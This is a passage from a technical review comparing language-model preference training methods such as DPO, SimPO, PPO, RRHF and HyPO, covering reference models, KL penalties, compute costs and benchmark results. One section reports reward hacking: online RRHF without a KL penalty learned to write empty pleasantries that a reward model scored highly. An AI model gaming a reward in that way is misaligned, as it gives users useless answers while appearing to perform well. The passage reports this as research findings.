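Meng and colleagues measured the KL divergence between SimPO's policy and the starting model during training, using Mistral-Base and several values of β. The divergence stayed reasonably small. Raising β reduced it for both SimPO and DPO, especially for DPO at high values. In this setting, a smaller β gave better AlpacaEval 2 results despite the greater divergence. Meng and colleagues suggest that staying close to a weak reference model may have little benefit. With Llama-3-Instruct, a stronger starting model, a large β such as 10 sometimes worked better.

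However, Meng and colleagues computed the divergence on preferred responses from a held-out set, whereas the KL penalty in PPO uses responses from the policy itself. Their measurement could therefore miss a change in what the policy writes, because the policy could still assign sensible probabilities to the held-out responses. They acknowledge that without explicit regularisation SimPO could in principle reach a low loss while its output degenerates, but they saw no such collapse in well-tuned runs.

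DPO may not preserve a model's existing abilities much better than SimPO, even though only DPO uses a reference model. Llama-3-Instruct lost between 18 and 19 percentage points of accuracy on GSM8K math problems with either method. The reference model offsets DPO's reward on chat responses, which evidently did little to preserve arithmetic.

### What the reference model costs

Meng and colleagues found that training Llama-3-Base on eight H100 GPUs took roughly 20% less time with SimPO than with a standard DPO implementation, and about 10% less memory per GPU. These differences are much smaller than the doubling of memory and processing time that Xu and colleagues object to.

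Most of the difference comes from how much computation each model needs. Training the policy takes a forward pass, which computes the probabilities, and a backward pass, which computes the gradients and takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass. The reference model needs only a forward pass. The policy therefore needs about three times as much computation as the reference model, so removing the reference model should save about a quarter of the total. The doubling that Xu and colleagues report applies only to the forward pass.

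With the Adam optimiser, full training often takes about 16 bytes of memory for each parameter of the policy, while a frozen reference model takes 2. The reference model would then account for 2 of 18 bytes, or 11%, before counting the memory for intermediate results. Training only 0.1% of the parameters, as in the CPO experiments, removes most of the optimiser's share, so a second full copy could come close to doubling the memory. But the policy and the reference model then share nearly all their parameters, and a program can store the shared ones once.

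DPO's offset also never changes during offline training, so a developer can compute it in advance. For UltraFeedback's roughly 61,000 training pairs, the program would store about 122,000 log-probabilities, which take up almost no space, and could then unload the reference model. Meng and colleagues concede in a footnote that DPO would need no more memory than SimPO if the reference model ran separately from training, though they say this isn't standard practice.

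Computing the reference model's probabilities before training saves memory but not necessarily time, because the model still has to process every response once. It saves time when the probabilities are reused, either in several passes over the data or in several runs with different values of β. It doesn't help online training, including PPO, because each new response needs its own reference probabilities.

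### Pairs on which the reference model favours the rejected response

DPO weights each pair by how far the policy has moved from the reference model, regardless of whether the policy now ranks the pair correctly. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-Based Preference Optimization* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2026, a different group from the one behind RRHF) examines the pairs where this matters most. It calls them pessimistic pairs, meaning that the reference model gives the rejected response a higher log-probability than the chosen one.

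Suppose that β is 1 and that the reference model's log-probability is 3 lower for the preferred response than for the rejected one. Training narrows the policy's gap from 3 to 1. DPO's margin is now −1 + 3 = 2, and the weight it gives this pair has fallen to σ(−2) = 0.12, although the policy is still more likely to write the rejected response. Yuan, Yu and colleagues call this premature satisfaction. Without a reference model, the weight would be σ(1) = 0.73.

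Their remedy, Hybrid-DPO (HyPO), keeps the offset when it is positive and sets it to zero when it is negative. The table shows the weights for a policy that is still behind by 1, with β = 1.

| Preferred minus rejected log-probability, reference model | DPO | No reference model | HyPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.12 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| 0 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.95 |

HyPO always uses the larger of the other two weights. On pessimistic pairs it removes the limit on how far the policy moves from the starting model, so any gain in correct rankings also leaves the policy somewhat further from that model.

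A better reference model reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Yuan, Yu and colleagues compared three versions of Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback's training pairs: the base model, the SFT model, and one trained with SimPO. Even for the SimPO model, about 45% of the pairs were pessimistic.

That share probably overstates how often the model misjudges quality. The calculation uses summed log-probabilities, so many pairs count as pessimistic only because the preferred response is longer. Length can also affect whether the policy seems "still wrong". In the worked pair, the policy ranks the two responses incorrectly by summed log-probability but correctly by SimPO's average.

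The best-controlled test of clipping the offset compared DPO with HyPO, which adds the clipping. Both methods started from the same SFT checkpoint of Llama-3-8B and used the same settings. The policy ranked 55.9% of evaluation pairs correctly by summed log-probability after DPO and 60.4% after HyPO. HyPO won 55.9% of direct comparisons with DPO on AlpacaEval 2. Training took 7.1 hours with one method and 7.2 with the other.

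Clipping produced only part of the headline result, an average relative improvement of 41.2% over DPO. For the main experiments, Yuan, Yu and colleagues also used a SimPO-trained model as the reference and subtracted a constant of 10 from the difference in log-probabilities, much like SimPO's margin. With the Llama-3 models, the full method was 8.9 points ahead of DPO, averaged over win rates with and without length control. Removing both additions lowered this average by 4.2 points, so clipping accounts for about half of the gain.

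The early fading of DPO's training signal can also be useful. If an annotator has labelled a pair the wrong way round, the reference model may correctly favour the response marked as rejected, and DPO soon stops training against that response. HyPO continues to train against it, and Yuan, Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their method may amplify errors in very noisy data.

### Online training without a reference model

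The stored responses in offline training limit what the policy can learn to exploit. The online version of RRHF removes that limit. Every 32 updates, Yuan and colleagues refreshed the model that wrote the responses, and they scored the new responses with the same reward model as before.

| Training, starting from Alpaca | Average reward | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | −1.18 | 14.34 |
| PPO | −1.03 | 13.84 |
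| RRHF, offline | −1.02 | 14.75 |
| RRHF, online | 0.34 | 63.78 |
| RRHF, online with a KL penalty | −0.86 | 19.76 |

The reward of 0.34 was far higher than any other in the experiments, but the responses were useless. The policy had learned to write strings of pleasantries, thanking the user, accepting thanks in return and offering more help, without answering anything. The reward model gave this text high scores, and the loss had no term to discourage it.

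The RRHF paper then subtracted a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 from each response's score, as in PPO. RRHF uses only the order of the scores, so the penalty matters only when it changes the ranking. A response loses a one-point lead only if its log-ratio between policy and reference model is at least 100 higher than the other response's. The log-ratio is a sum over all the tokens of a response, so it can grow large, and the penalty proved strong enough despite its small coefficient. The reward settled at −0.86, better than with PPO or offline RRHF, and the perplexity was much more normal than without the penalty.

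The fix required a reference model and another setting to tune, which Yuan and colleagues say went against their original intention. RRHF can therefore do without a reference model only if it is trained offline, or at least if the responses are rarely refreshed.

*Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* examines the same question for SimPO, starting from theory. Suppose the KL penalty in the usual RLHF objective uses a uniform reference over N possible responses. Then

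KL(π ‖ U) = log N − H(π)

where H is the entropy of the policy, a measure of how evenly it spreads its probability. Penalising distance from the uniform model is thus the same as rewarding entropy. The derivation then runs as it does for DPO, and the result is CPO's preference term. Dividing by length and subtracting γ turns it into SimPO's loss, but the paper presents both steps as practical additions that don't follow from the theory.

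The experiments trained Pythia models of three sizes to summarise posts, using a learned reward and an algorithm that, like GRPO, works without a value model. One set of runs had the usual KL penalty. In the other set, the reward was

r(x, y) − (β/|y|) log π_θ(y | x)

which needs no reference model and pays the policy for writing responses it considers unlikely. GPT-4o-mini compared the summaries with human-written ones.

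At a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, models of all three sizes over-optimised the reward with only the entropy bonus. Lowering the rate to 10⁻⁷ stabilised the models with 1 billion and 6.9 billion parameters. The 1-billion-parameter model improved on its starting point, but did about as well with the entropy bonus set to zero, so its stability didn't depend on the bonus. The 2.8-billion-parameter model failed to beat its starting point with any entropy setting, even at a rate of 5 × 10⁻⁸. With a KL penalty, it trained well at 10⁻⁶.

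For example, the policy might assign a log-probability of −20 to each of two responses of equal length, an ordinary summary and a piece of nonsense. The reference model assigns −22 to the summary and −80 to the nonsense. With β = 0.05, the KL penalty is 0.1 for the summary and 3 for the nonsense. The entropy bonus is the same for both because it depends only on the probability the policy assigns to a response, not on whether the response resembles ordinary language.

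The researchers tried to make the 2.8-billion-parameter model take smaller steps by reducing PPO's clipping range to as little as 0.0001, but the policy still changed more and more from one update to the next until it over-optimised. Reversing the sign of the entropy term stabilised the smallest model at the higher learning rate but produced no stable improvement at 2.8 billion parameters.

These runs cover one task with one random seed each, and the middle-sized model oddly did worst. They maximised a learned reward with an entropy bonus, so they don't test SimPO's own loss on fresh pairs. Together with the RRHF run, they show that good offline results without a reference model don't predict what happens when the policy generates its own training data.

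### Updating or replacing the reference model

Developers can also update the reference model during training, rather than freeze it or remove it. Trust-Region DPO (TR-DPO) does this so that the reference model follows the policy.

In the premature-satisfaction example, the policy had narrowed its deficit from 3 to 1, and DPO's weight had dropped to 0.12. If the current policy becomes the reference model, the offset changes from −3 to −1, the margin returns to 0 and the weight to 0.5. Training resumes on the pair, and after enough reference updates the policy can reach the right order. However, the reference model no longer ties the policy to its starting point. Like PPO's recent copy π_old, it limits how far the policy moves in each stage but not in total.

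Yuan, Yu and colleagues tested TR-DPO alongside other ways of handling the reference model. The table gives percentage length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2. RainbowPO combines the ordinary reference model with a constant margin and normalises for length.

| Method | Reference model | Mistral-Base | Mistral-Instruct | Llama-3-Base | Llama-3-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Frozen | 22.6 | 35.1 | 24.3 | 40.9 |
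| TR-DPO | Updated | 24.9 | 36.5 | 31.8 | 46.7 |
| RainbowPO | Mixed with a constant margin | 28.4 | 35.7 | 30.3 | 46.7 |
| SimPO | None | 27.3 | 38.4 | 30.7 | 46.0 |
| HyPO | SimPO-trained, with clipped offset | 32.8 | 38.9 | 34.7 | 49.5 |

Updating the reference model raised scores by 1.4 to 7.5 points in all four settings. TR-DPO scored slightly higher than SimPO with the Llama models and about 2 points lower with the Mistral models, so the table doesn't show whether it's better to update the reference model or remove it. HyPO leads, but its scores don't reflect the extra work of first training its reference model with SimPO.

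The reference model can also come from a different model family than the policy. In *Intelligently Weighting Multiple Reference Models for Direct Preference Optimization of LLMs*, Wu and Echarghaoui (2025) trained a small policy, Qwen2.5-0.5B, with length-normalised DPO, using seven reference models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, both singly and in mixtures. On a safety dataset, six of the seven models, each used alone, did better than any mixture. On UltraFeedback, only one mixture did better than the single models, by an amount that may be noise, and several other mixtures broke down numerically within the first five batches. Wu and Echarghaoui had expected mixtures to work best, because a small policy might pick up different strengths from each model.

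They also found that the choice of single reference model mattered little. They compare the reference model to the zero in ridge regression, a statistical method that pulls estimates towards zero to stabilise them, even though nobody believes zero is the right answer. They think the policy learns mostly from the preference pairs, while the reference model mainly helps keep the policy's language coherent.

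This seems to conflict with HyPO, where replacing the SimPO-trained reference model with the ordinary one lowered the score by 4.1 points, but the two experiments measured different things. Wu and Echarghaoui counted how often the policy gave the preferred response in a test pair the higher average log-probability, and the online experiments of Tang and colleagues showed that a policy can rank responses well but still write bad ones. Wu and Echarghaoui also trained on only 5,000 pairs. Because they had no run without a reference model, their results can't show whether it contributed anything. The idea of a coherence check also suits PPO better than DPO, whose reference model is never applied to what the policy writes.

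## Which method performs better: the comparisons and their limits

The papers that introduced RRHF, CPO and SimPO each include an experiment in which the new method matched or beat an older one. Those experiments used different models, data and tests, so their scores can't be combined into one ranking. Later studies compared several methods under the same conditions, but none covers all five.

### The inventors' own tests

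Yuan and colleagues compared RRHF with PPO from three starting models. A score closer to zero is better.

| Starting model | Before preference training | PPO | RRHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | −1.89 | −1.62 | −1.34 |
| Alpaca-sft | −1.46 | −1.25 | −1.19 |
| Alpaca | −1.18 | −1.03 | −1.03 |

RRHF and PPO perform equally well with Alpaca. RRHF's figure is the average of three runs, and it improved to −0.96 when RRHF sampled its training responses in the same way as PPO. Human raters comparing the two Alpaca models preferred RRHF 27 times in 100 and PPO 25 times, with 48 ties. These ratings are a draw, although Yuan and colleagues write that RRHF outperforms PPO. The raters preferred RRHF's answers to the dataset's own preferred responses by 59 to 11.

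The PPO runs took their settings from trlX, an open-source training library, where they were used for a different model with 6 billion parameters. The experiment therefore shows that RRHF can match PPO when PPO uses those settings, but PPO might have done better with settings tuned for Alpaca.

CPO's main result is for translation out of English. On the KIWI-XXL metric, CPO raised the starting model's score from 82.66 to 85.74, while DPO lowered it to 82.07. Most of this gap comes from CPO's supervised term, and DPO was run with its default β. The result supports CPO as a way to improve a translation model, but it provides little evidence about chat or about how CPO would compare with a well-tuned DPO.

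The SimPO paper has the widest of the three comparisons. Meng and colleagues tested four of the five methods on four starting models and tuned each method's settings. The table gives length-controlled win rates (%) on AlpacaEval 2.

| Method | Mistral-Base | Mistral-Instruct | Llama-3-Base | Llama-3-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | 8.4 | 17.1 | 6.2 | 26.0 |
| CPO | 9.8 | 23.8 | 10.8 | 28.9 |
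| RRHF | 11.6 | 25.3 | 12.1 | 31.3 |
| DPO | 15.1 | 26.8 | 18.2 | 40.3 |
| SimPO | 21.5 | 32.1 | 22.0 | 44.7 |

The methods rank in the same order in every column, and SimPO leads DPO by 3.8 to 6.4 points. This is good evidence that SimPO performs better than DPO on this benchmark with models of 7 to 8 billion parameters.

The comparison is weaker evidence about RRHF, which received only one pair of responses per prompt. In the two Instruct settings, RRHF could have used all five scored responses to each prompt, which would have given it ten comparisons instead of one. The pair did include the best of the five, and in the RRHF paper, the method's performance depended largely on the quality of the best response. Using only two responses may therefore have hurt RRHF only slightly, but nobody measured the effect.

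PPO is missing from the table. Meng and colleagues cite existing studies of DPO and PPO and leave a comparison of PPO with SimPO to future work.

SimPO's developers also released a version of Google's Gemma-2-9B-it trained with SimPO, which rose from 36th to 25th place on Chatbot Arena, a public site where users vote on anonymous answers. In September 2024 it ranked first there among models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. Comparisons in this literature rarely use human votes, but these votes compare the model with its starting point and with other developers' models, so they don't show whether DPO would have produced the same rise.

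### PPO against DPO

Two studies from 2024 compared PPO and DPO at length, and both favoured PPO. They used models that are now old.

Xu, Fu and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on the Helpful and Harmless dataset, which the original RRHF experiments also used. They scored the models with a reward model that they had not used in training, and asked GPT-4 to compare each model's answers with those of the SFT model. The last three columns give the results per 100 comparisons.

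| Method | Reward | Won against SFT | Tied | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.532 | – | – | – |
| RRHF | 0.523 | 29 | 37 | 34 |
| DPO | 0.611 | 53 | 31 | 16 |
| Iterated DPO | 0.678 | 54 | 33 | 13 |
| PPO | 0.718 | 58 | 29 | 13 |

When GPT-4 compared answers from PPO and DPO, it preferred PPO's 42 times and DPO's 30 times. PPO's lead was smaller, 36 to 28, against iterated DPO, which trains on new responses from the model itself. Some of DPO's deficit therefore came from training on stored data.

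On a safety dataset, PPO and iterated DPO both gave safe answers more than 99% of the time, but PPO's answers were much more helpful. A separate model scored helpfulness at 1.69 for PPO and −2.96 for iterated DPO, where zero is the score of a model released with the dataset.

The differences were larger in programming. The next table shows the share of introductory problems in APPS, a collection of programming exercises, that Code Llama models solved within five attempts.

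| Model size | SFT | Iterated DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 30.0% | 20.9% | 29.4% |
| 13 billion | 33.7% | 33.0% | 36.4% |
| 34 billion | 38.6% | 34.2% | 44.4% |

PPO improved on the SFT model only at the two larger sizes, and iterated DPO did not at any size. On CodeContest, a harder set of competition problems, the 34-billion-parameter SFT model solved 15.2% of them, PPO raised this to 22.4%, and iterated DPO lowered it to 3.2%. Ordinary DPO solved none and produced many meaningless fragments of code.

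In these programming experiments, PPO's reward came from running each program on test cases. That reward was nearly perfect, and PPO had no reward model whose mistakes it could exploit, so the results don't show how well PPO works with a learned reward. DPO's score of exactly zero suggests that its training run broke down. DPO can fail badly on this kind of data, but the score is a poor estimate of what it could achieve with other settings or an added supervised term.

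Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, found a much smaller advantage for PPO. They trained Tülu 2 13B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, with each method on five datasets. For each dataset, they used the same preference pairs to train the DPO model and PPO's reward model. The scores are averages over tests of factual knowledge, reasoning, coding, truthfulness, safety and instruction-following.

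| Preference data | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena 2023 | 54.7 | 55.9 |
| StackExchange | 56.7 | 57.3 |
| Helpful and Harmless | 57.8 | 57.9 |
| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 |
| UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 |

PPO scored higher than DPO on every dataset, by an average of 0.7 points, a statistically significant difference. But the choice of data mattered more. Training with DPO on UltraFeedback pairs instead of the same number of Helpful and Harmless pairs added 3.2 points, while switching from DPO to PPO never added more than 1.2. The average scores of DPO models trained on 14 datasets of different sizes ranged from 51.5 to 61.0.

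The average also hides gains and losses in individual categories. PPO scored 2.9 points higher than DPO in coding and 2.3 higher in safety, but 2.5 lower in truthfulness. DPO could have had the higher average if truthfulness had been given more weight. Ivison and colleagues noticed that the PPO models were far more likely than the DPO models to write out their reasoning on mathematics problems, even without being shown examples. They suggest this as a reason for PPO's better reasoning scores.

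PPO can also benefit from a larger reward model, whereas DPO does not use a separate reward model at all. Increasing the reward model from 13 to 70 billion parameters raised the PPO policy's score on GSM8K's mathematics problems from 53% to 58%. Its overall average rose only from 62.2 to 62.8, even though the larger reward model was much better.

PPO did less well in a newer and broader test. *RLHF Algorithms Ranked* (Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues, 2025) evaluated seventeen algorithms on summarisation and on the Helpful and Harmless data, with extensive searches over each algorithm's settings. It used one learned reward model and one rule-based reward. The methods that did consistently well were IPO, DPO, GRPO, REINFORCE (a simpler ancestor of PPO) and best-of-n sampling.

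PPO, RRHF, CPO and SimPO are not among these five, but that doesn't prove they lost, because they may not have been tested. The list shows that DPO can compete with online methods after careful tuning. It also weakens the idea that online training needs PPO's extra parts, since GRPO and REINFORCE don't use a value model.

### DPO against SimPO

SimPO outperformed DPO in some independent tests but not in others. Yuan, Yu and colleagues, who developed HyPO, also found SimPO ahead on AlpacaEval 2 with all four starting models, by 3.3 to 6.4 points. Their models and benchmark were much the same as in the SimPO paper, so this is more a replication than a test in new conditions.

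*The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2025) tested eight offline methods, including DPO and SimPO, on several models and tasks. Most methods were tested with at least six values of β and four learning rates, and the experiments took about 651 days of processor time. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) compared methods on GSM8K at four model sizes, using the same software and mostly fixed settings. The table compares the results.

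| Study | Model | Test | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meng and colleagues | Llama-3-Instruct 8B | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 40.3 | 44.7 |
| Gorbatovski and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | Arena-Hard | 19.0 | 21.5 |
| Gorbatovski and colleagues | Llama 3.2 3B | Summaries, judged by GPT-4o | 91.2 | 91.6 |
| Gorbatovski and colleagues | Qwen2.5 7B | Average of six mathematics tests | 30.2 | 28.9 |
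| Li | Qwen2.5 1.5B Instruct | GSM8K | 49.1 | 38.7 |
| Li | Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | GSM8K | 83.9 | 85.8 |

SimPO does well in chat, SimPO and DPO perform about equally on summaries, and DPO does better in mathematics except in the last row. Gorbatovski and colleagues conclude that, after tuning, the methods they tested perform similarly to DPO or worse. Their Arena-Hard results are slightly more favorable to SimPO, which scored highest of the eight methods with both Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. For the Llama model, though, each score has an uncertainty of almost 2 points in either direction, so a lead of 2.5 points is not decisive.

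Their main finding concerns the difference between pairwise and pointwise losses. A pairwise loss depends on the gap between the preferred and the rejected response, whereas a pointwise loss pushes the preferred response up and the rejected one down separately. With Llama 3.1 8B, all four pairwise methods beat all four pointwise ones, with Arena-Hard scores of 19.0 to 21.5 against 13.5 to 17.3. If the type of loss were unrelated to the scores, the pairwise methods would have a 1 in 70 chance of taking the top four places.

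DPO, SimPO, CPO's preference term, RRHF's ranking loss and the loss that trains PPO's reward model are all pairwise. The largest difference in the study is therefore not a difference among the five methods, which may partly explain why comparisons of them are so often close.

Zhao and colleagues' *RainbowPO* experiments also suggest that comparing the methods' components is more informative than comparing whole methods. Adding SimPO's length normalisation to DPO helped, but adding SimPO's margin did not. DPO users can therefore get some of SimPO's advantage in chat by adding length normalisation.

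Raheja and Pochhi recommend SimPO as the default choice in their January 2026 survey. The evidence supports this reasonably well for chat models of about 8 billion parameters, but not for mathematics or for very small models, where DPO or even plain SFT has done better. Li more narrowly recommends SimPO for models with at least 7 billion parameters and SFT for those with 1.5 billion or fewer.

### RRHF and CPO outside their own papers

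The independent results for RRHF are poor. It came third of four in the SimPO paper, and in Xu, Fu and colleagues' experiment it scored slightly below the SFT model and far below PPO. This seems to contradict the original result, in which RRHF tied with PPO. Better tuning of PPO can't explain the difference, because PPO already scored 0.706 on this dataset before the improvements that raised it to 0.718.

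A more likely reason is that Yuan and colleagues used the same reward model for training and grading, so a policy could score well by fitting that model's biases. The choice of training responses may also have differed, and RRHF depends heavily on that choice.

CPO's results vary more. It scored lowest of the four methods on AlpacaEval 2. In Li's test of 20 preference losses on 1.5-billion-parameter models, CPO scored 51.4% on GSM8K, slightly above DPO's 49.8%, but the difference is not statistically significant with five runs of each. SimPO scored 38.2% in the same test.

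The supervised term may explain why CPO and RRHF do worse in chat than in other tasks. Gorbatovski and colleagues tested ORPO, which also has no reference model, with and without such a term. Starting from an SFT model, ORPO reached a length-controlled win rate of 24.1% without the term and 13.4% with it. Zhao and colleagues saw a smaller drop in performance when they added a supervised term to DPO. Both results are consistent with this explanation, but neither experiment used CPO or RRHF.

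These studies directly compare eight of the ten possible pairs of methods, though only the SimPO paper compares RRHF with CPO or SimPO. None compares PPO with CPO or SimPO, and those results can't be inferred from the other comparisons. For example, SimPO and PPO each beat DPO, but in different sets of experiments, which don't show how SimPO and PPO would compare on the same task.

### How tuning changes the order

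PPO is the clearest example of how much tuning matters. Xu, Fu and colleagues started with a basic version and added their three main improvements one at a time. The programming columns are for the 34-billion-parameter model.

| Version of PPO | Dialogue reward | APPS, introductory | APPS, competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model, for comparison | 0.532 | 38.6% | 3.9% |
| Basic PPO, batches of 64 | 0.706 | 18.0% | 1.1% |
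| With rescaled advantages | 0.716 | 38.1% | 4.6% |
| With larger batches | 0.716 | 42.3% | 7.5% |
| With a moving reference model | 0.718 | 44.4% | 9.1% |

In dialogue, even the basic version of PPO would have beaten DPO. In programming, training with that version cut the SFT model's score by more than half, and a study that tested only that version would have found iterated DPO, at 34.2%, far better than PPO. Since all the versions are PPO, a claim such as "PPO beats DPO on code" is incomplete without the settings.

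PPO can also fail after a seemingly harmless change to its training prompts. When Ivison and colleagues trained a Llama 3 8B model with PPO and a large reward model, its average score was 65.8, compared with 64.1 for DPO. After they replaced some of the UltraFeedback prompts with math and code prompts, the average fell to 58.9, below the SFT model's 61.3. The reasoning score fell the most, from 60.8 to 40.6, although the new prompts were meant to improve it.

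The simpler methods are easier to run but still need tuning, because no single default suits every combination of model and task. In Gorbatovski and colleagues' search, DPO's best β ranged from 0.003 for chat with Llama 3.1 8B to 0.1 for mathematics with Qwen2.5 7B. SimPO's ranged from 0.5 for summaries to 20 for mathematics.

This also means the SimPO paper may have underestimated DPO by not testing low enough values of β. Meng and colleagues searched between 0.01 and 0.1, but Gorbatovski and colleagues found that the best value was 0.005 or lower in two of their three chat setups. The models and training data were not identical, so the best value may have been higher in the SimPO paper's experiments.

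In Li's study, SimPO was the method with unusual settings. It ran with β = 0.1 and γ = 0.5, although Meng and colleagues advise a β between 2.0 and 2.5. These settings make γ/β equal to 5, so a pair reaches the target margin only if the geometric mean of the token probabilities is at least e⁵, or about 148, times as high for the preferred response as for the rejected one. In the SimPO paper, the required factor was never above 2.2.

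The settings also remove most of the difference in weight between learned and unlearned pairs. The table shows the weight each version gives a pair, depending on how much higher the preferred response's average log-probability is than the rejected response's.

| Lead of the preferred response | β = 2, γ = 1 | β = 0.1, γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| −1 (wrong order) | 0.95 | 0.65 |
| 0 | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| 1 (right order) | 0.27 | 0.60 |

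With the usual settings, a pair in the wrong order gets more than three times the weight of a pair in the right order. With Li's settings the weights are almost equal, so training keeps working on pairs the policy has already learned. SimPO's last place among the 20 losses is therefore weak evidence of how it performs with the settings its inventors recommend. Li argues that using default settings reflects what practitioners do and that tuning would be unlikely to change the overall conclusion. That may be right for the other losses, since none was significantly better than DPO.

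### How model size can reverse the order

In Li's study, SimPO was the worst method on small models and the best on the largest. The table shows the percentage of GSM8K problems solved.

| Model size | Before training | SFT | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 19.6 | 34.0 | 34.0 | 26.1 |
| 1.5 billion | 31.2 | 54.4 | 49.1 | 38.7 |
| 3 billion | 10.7 | 18.4 | 14.4 | 6.9 |
| 7 billion | 75.8 | 76.4 | 83.9 | 85.8 |

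The runs at 7 billion parameters used LoRA, a technique that trains a small number of added parameters and leaves the rest unchanged. LoRA probably did not cause the reversal, because at 3 billion parameters it gave nearly the same results as training the whole model.

Much of the reversal seems to come from answer format. The benchmark's strict marking accepts an answer only in a prescribed form, which is why the model with 3 billion parameters appears so weak. Before any training, it solved 10.7% of the problems under strict marking and 62.9% under more flexible marking. At 7 billion parameters, SimPO's strict score was 4.9 points above its flexible score, while SFT's was 3.9 points below. The flexible scores are therefore about 80.9% for SimPO and 80.3% for SFT, so the gap shrinks from more than 9 points under strict marking to less than one. SimPO appears to have improved the larger model's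 answer format more than its ability to solve the problems.

The 2-point lead over DPO at 7 billion parameters is also uncertain. It amounts to 26 of 1,319 problems, and the study has no usable estimate of the variation between runs at this size because a programming error made repeated runs identical. Li corrected the error and repeated the experiments at the two middle sizes. DPO's two new runs at 3 billion parameters scored 16.5% and 12.4%, 4.1 points apart.

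The reversal does not hold in general either. Gorbatovski and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on mathematics, tuned both methods and tested on GSM8K. DPO scored 83.0% and SimPO 78.9%, the opposite order to Li's result at the same model size. Unlike Li, they started from the base model and fine-tuned it themselves. They also used different preference pairs and sampled several answers to each problem, whereas Li used only the most likely answer. Any of these differences could explain the opposite result.

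Model size seems to affect how much the choice of method matters. Gorbatovski and colleagues found little difference between pairwise and pointwise methods with models of 3 billion parameters, but a clear one in chat at 7 to 8 billion and in mathematics at 14 billion. They propose that methods differ most on tasks of moderate difficulty for the model, because every method succeeds on very easy tasks and the model has no spare capacity on very hard ones, whichever method is used. Size and difficulty are hard to separate in their experiments, so this remains a hypothesis, but it is a reason not to extrapolate from small models.

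### Judges, tasks and starting models

Even the same models can rank differently depending on how their answers are measured. The table gives three such measures, in per cent, for the four models that Meng and colleagues trained from Mistral-Instruct.

| Method | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2, raw | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| RRHF | 25.3 | 24.8 | 18.1 |
| DPO | 26.8 | 24.9 | 16.3 |
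| CPO | 23.8 | 28.8 | 22.6 |
| SimPO | 32.1 | 34.8 | 21.0 |

CPO is last on the first measure, second on the next and first on Arena-Hard. Meng and colleagues suggest that CPO won on Arena-Hard because its answers were about 50% longer than SimPO's, and CPO's drop from 28.8% to 23.8% under length control fits that explanation. Its 1.6-point lead is also within the uncertainty that Gorbatovski and colleagues report for similar Arena-Hard scores.

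The methods score almost the same on MT-Bench, the third benchmark in the SimPO paper. GPT-4 gave Llama-3-Instruct 8.0 out of 10 after training with DPO, CPO or SimPO, and 7.9 after training with RRHF. The test has only 80 questions, and Meng and colleagues think small differences in its scores are probably random.

The results depend on the task as much as on the judge. Li used five methods to train 1.5-billion-parameter models on GSM8K's training problems, and their scores on its test problems differed by up to 19.3 points. On MATH, a set of harder competition problems, the same models' scores differed by at most 0.54 points, and SimPO moved from last place to second. On three tests of general reasoning, the six methods tested were within 0.47 points of one another, and no model differed much from the model before this training. A large difference between methods may therefore appear only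 on the kind of problem in the training data.

DPO's result also depends strongly on the starting model. In the safety experiment of Xu, Fu and colleagues, DPO reached a safety rate of 55.4% when it started from a model that had not been trained on responses like those in the preference data. When the model was first fine-tuned on the dataset's safe responses, DPO reached 71.8%. PPO reached 99.5% without this step and 99.6% with it, so a comparison that skips the extra fine-tuning makes PPO's lead look larger.

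The amount of supervised fine-tuning (SFT) before preference training can also affect SimPO and DPO differently. Gorbatovski and colleagues fine-tuned starting models on 1% to 100% of UltraChat, a dataset of about 208,000 conversations. At 5% or less, DPO and IPO, which use a reference model, did better than the other methods. At about 10%, every method reached at least 95% of its full-dataset score. SimPO may therefore be a worse choice than DPO when good SFT data are scarce, although this experiment used only one model and one benchmark.

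### What developers have used

Benchmark results don't fully explain which methods published training recipes use. Earlier open models usually used DPO. Ivison and colleagues list Tülu 2, Zephyr and Mixtral-Instruct as examples, while Meta used PPO for Llama 2 Chat. The 2025 recipes for OLMo 3, Qwen 3 and others use GRPO, a variant of PPO, so counting only the models trained with PPO itself understates PPO's influence.

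A recipe can also combine methods in successive stages, so a model trained with reinforcement learning on mathematics may have been trained with DPO earlier. Developers can also adopt one part of a method without the rest. For example, the Tülu models use length normalisation from SimPO, according to *AlphaPO*.

These examples are too few to show how common each method is, and popularity is weak evidence of quality. Ivison and colleagues say DPO is widely used in the open-source community because it is easy to implement, but PPO performed better in their own experiments.
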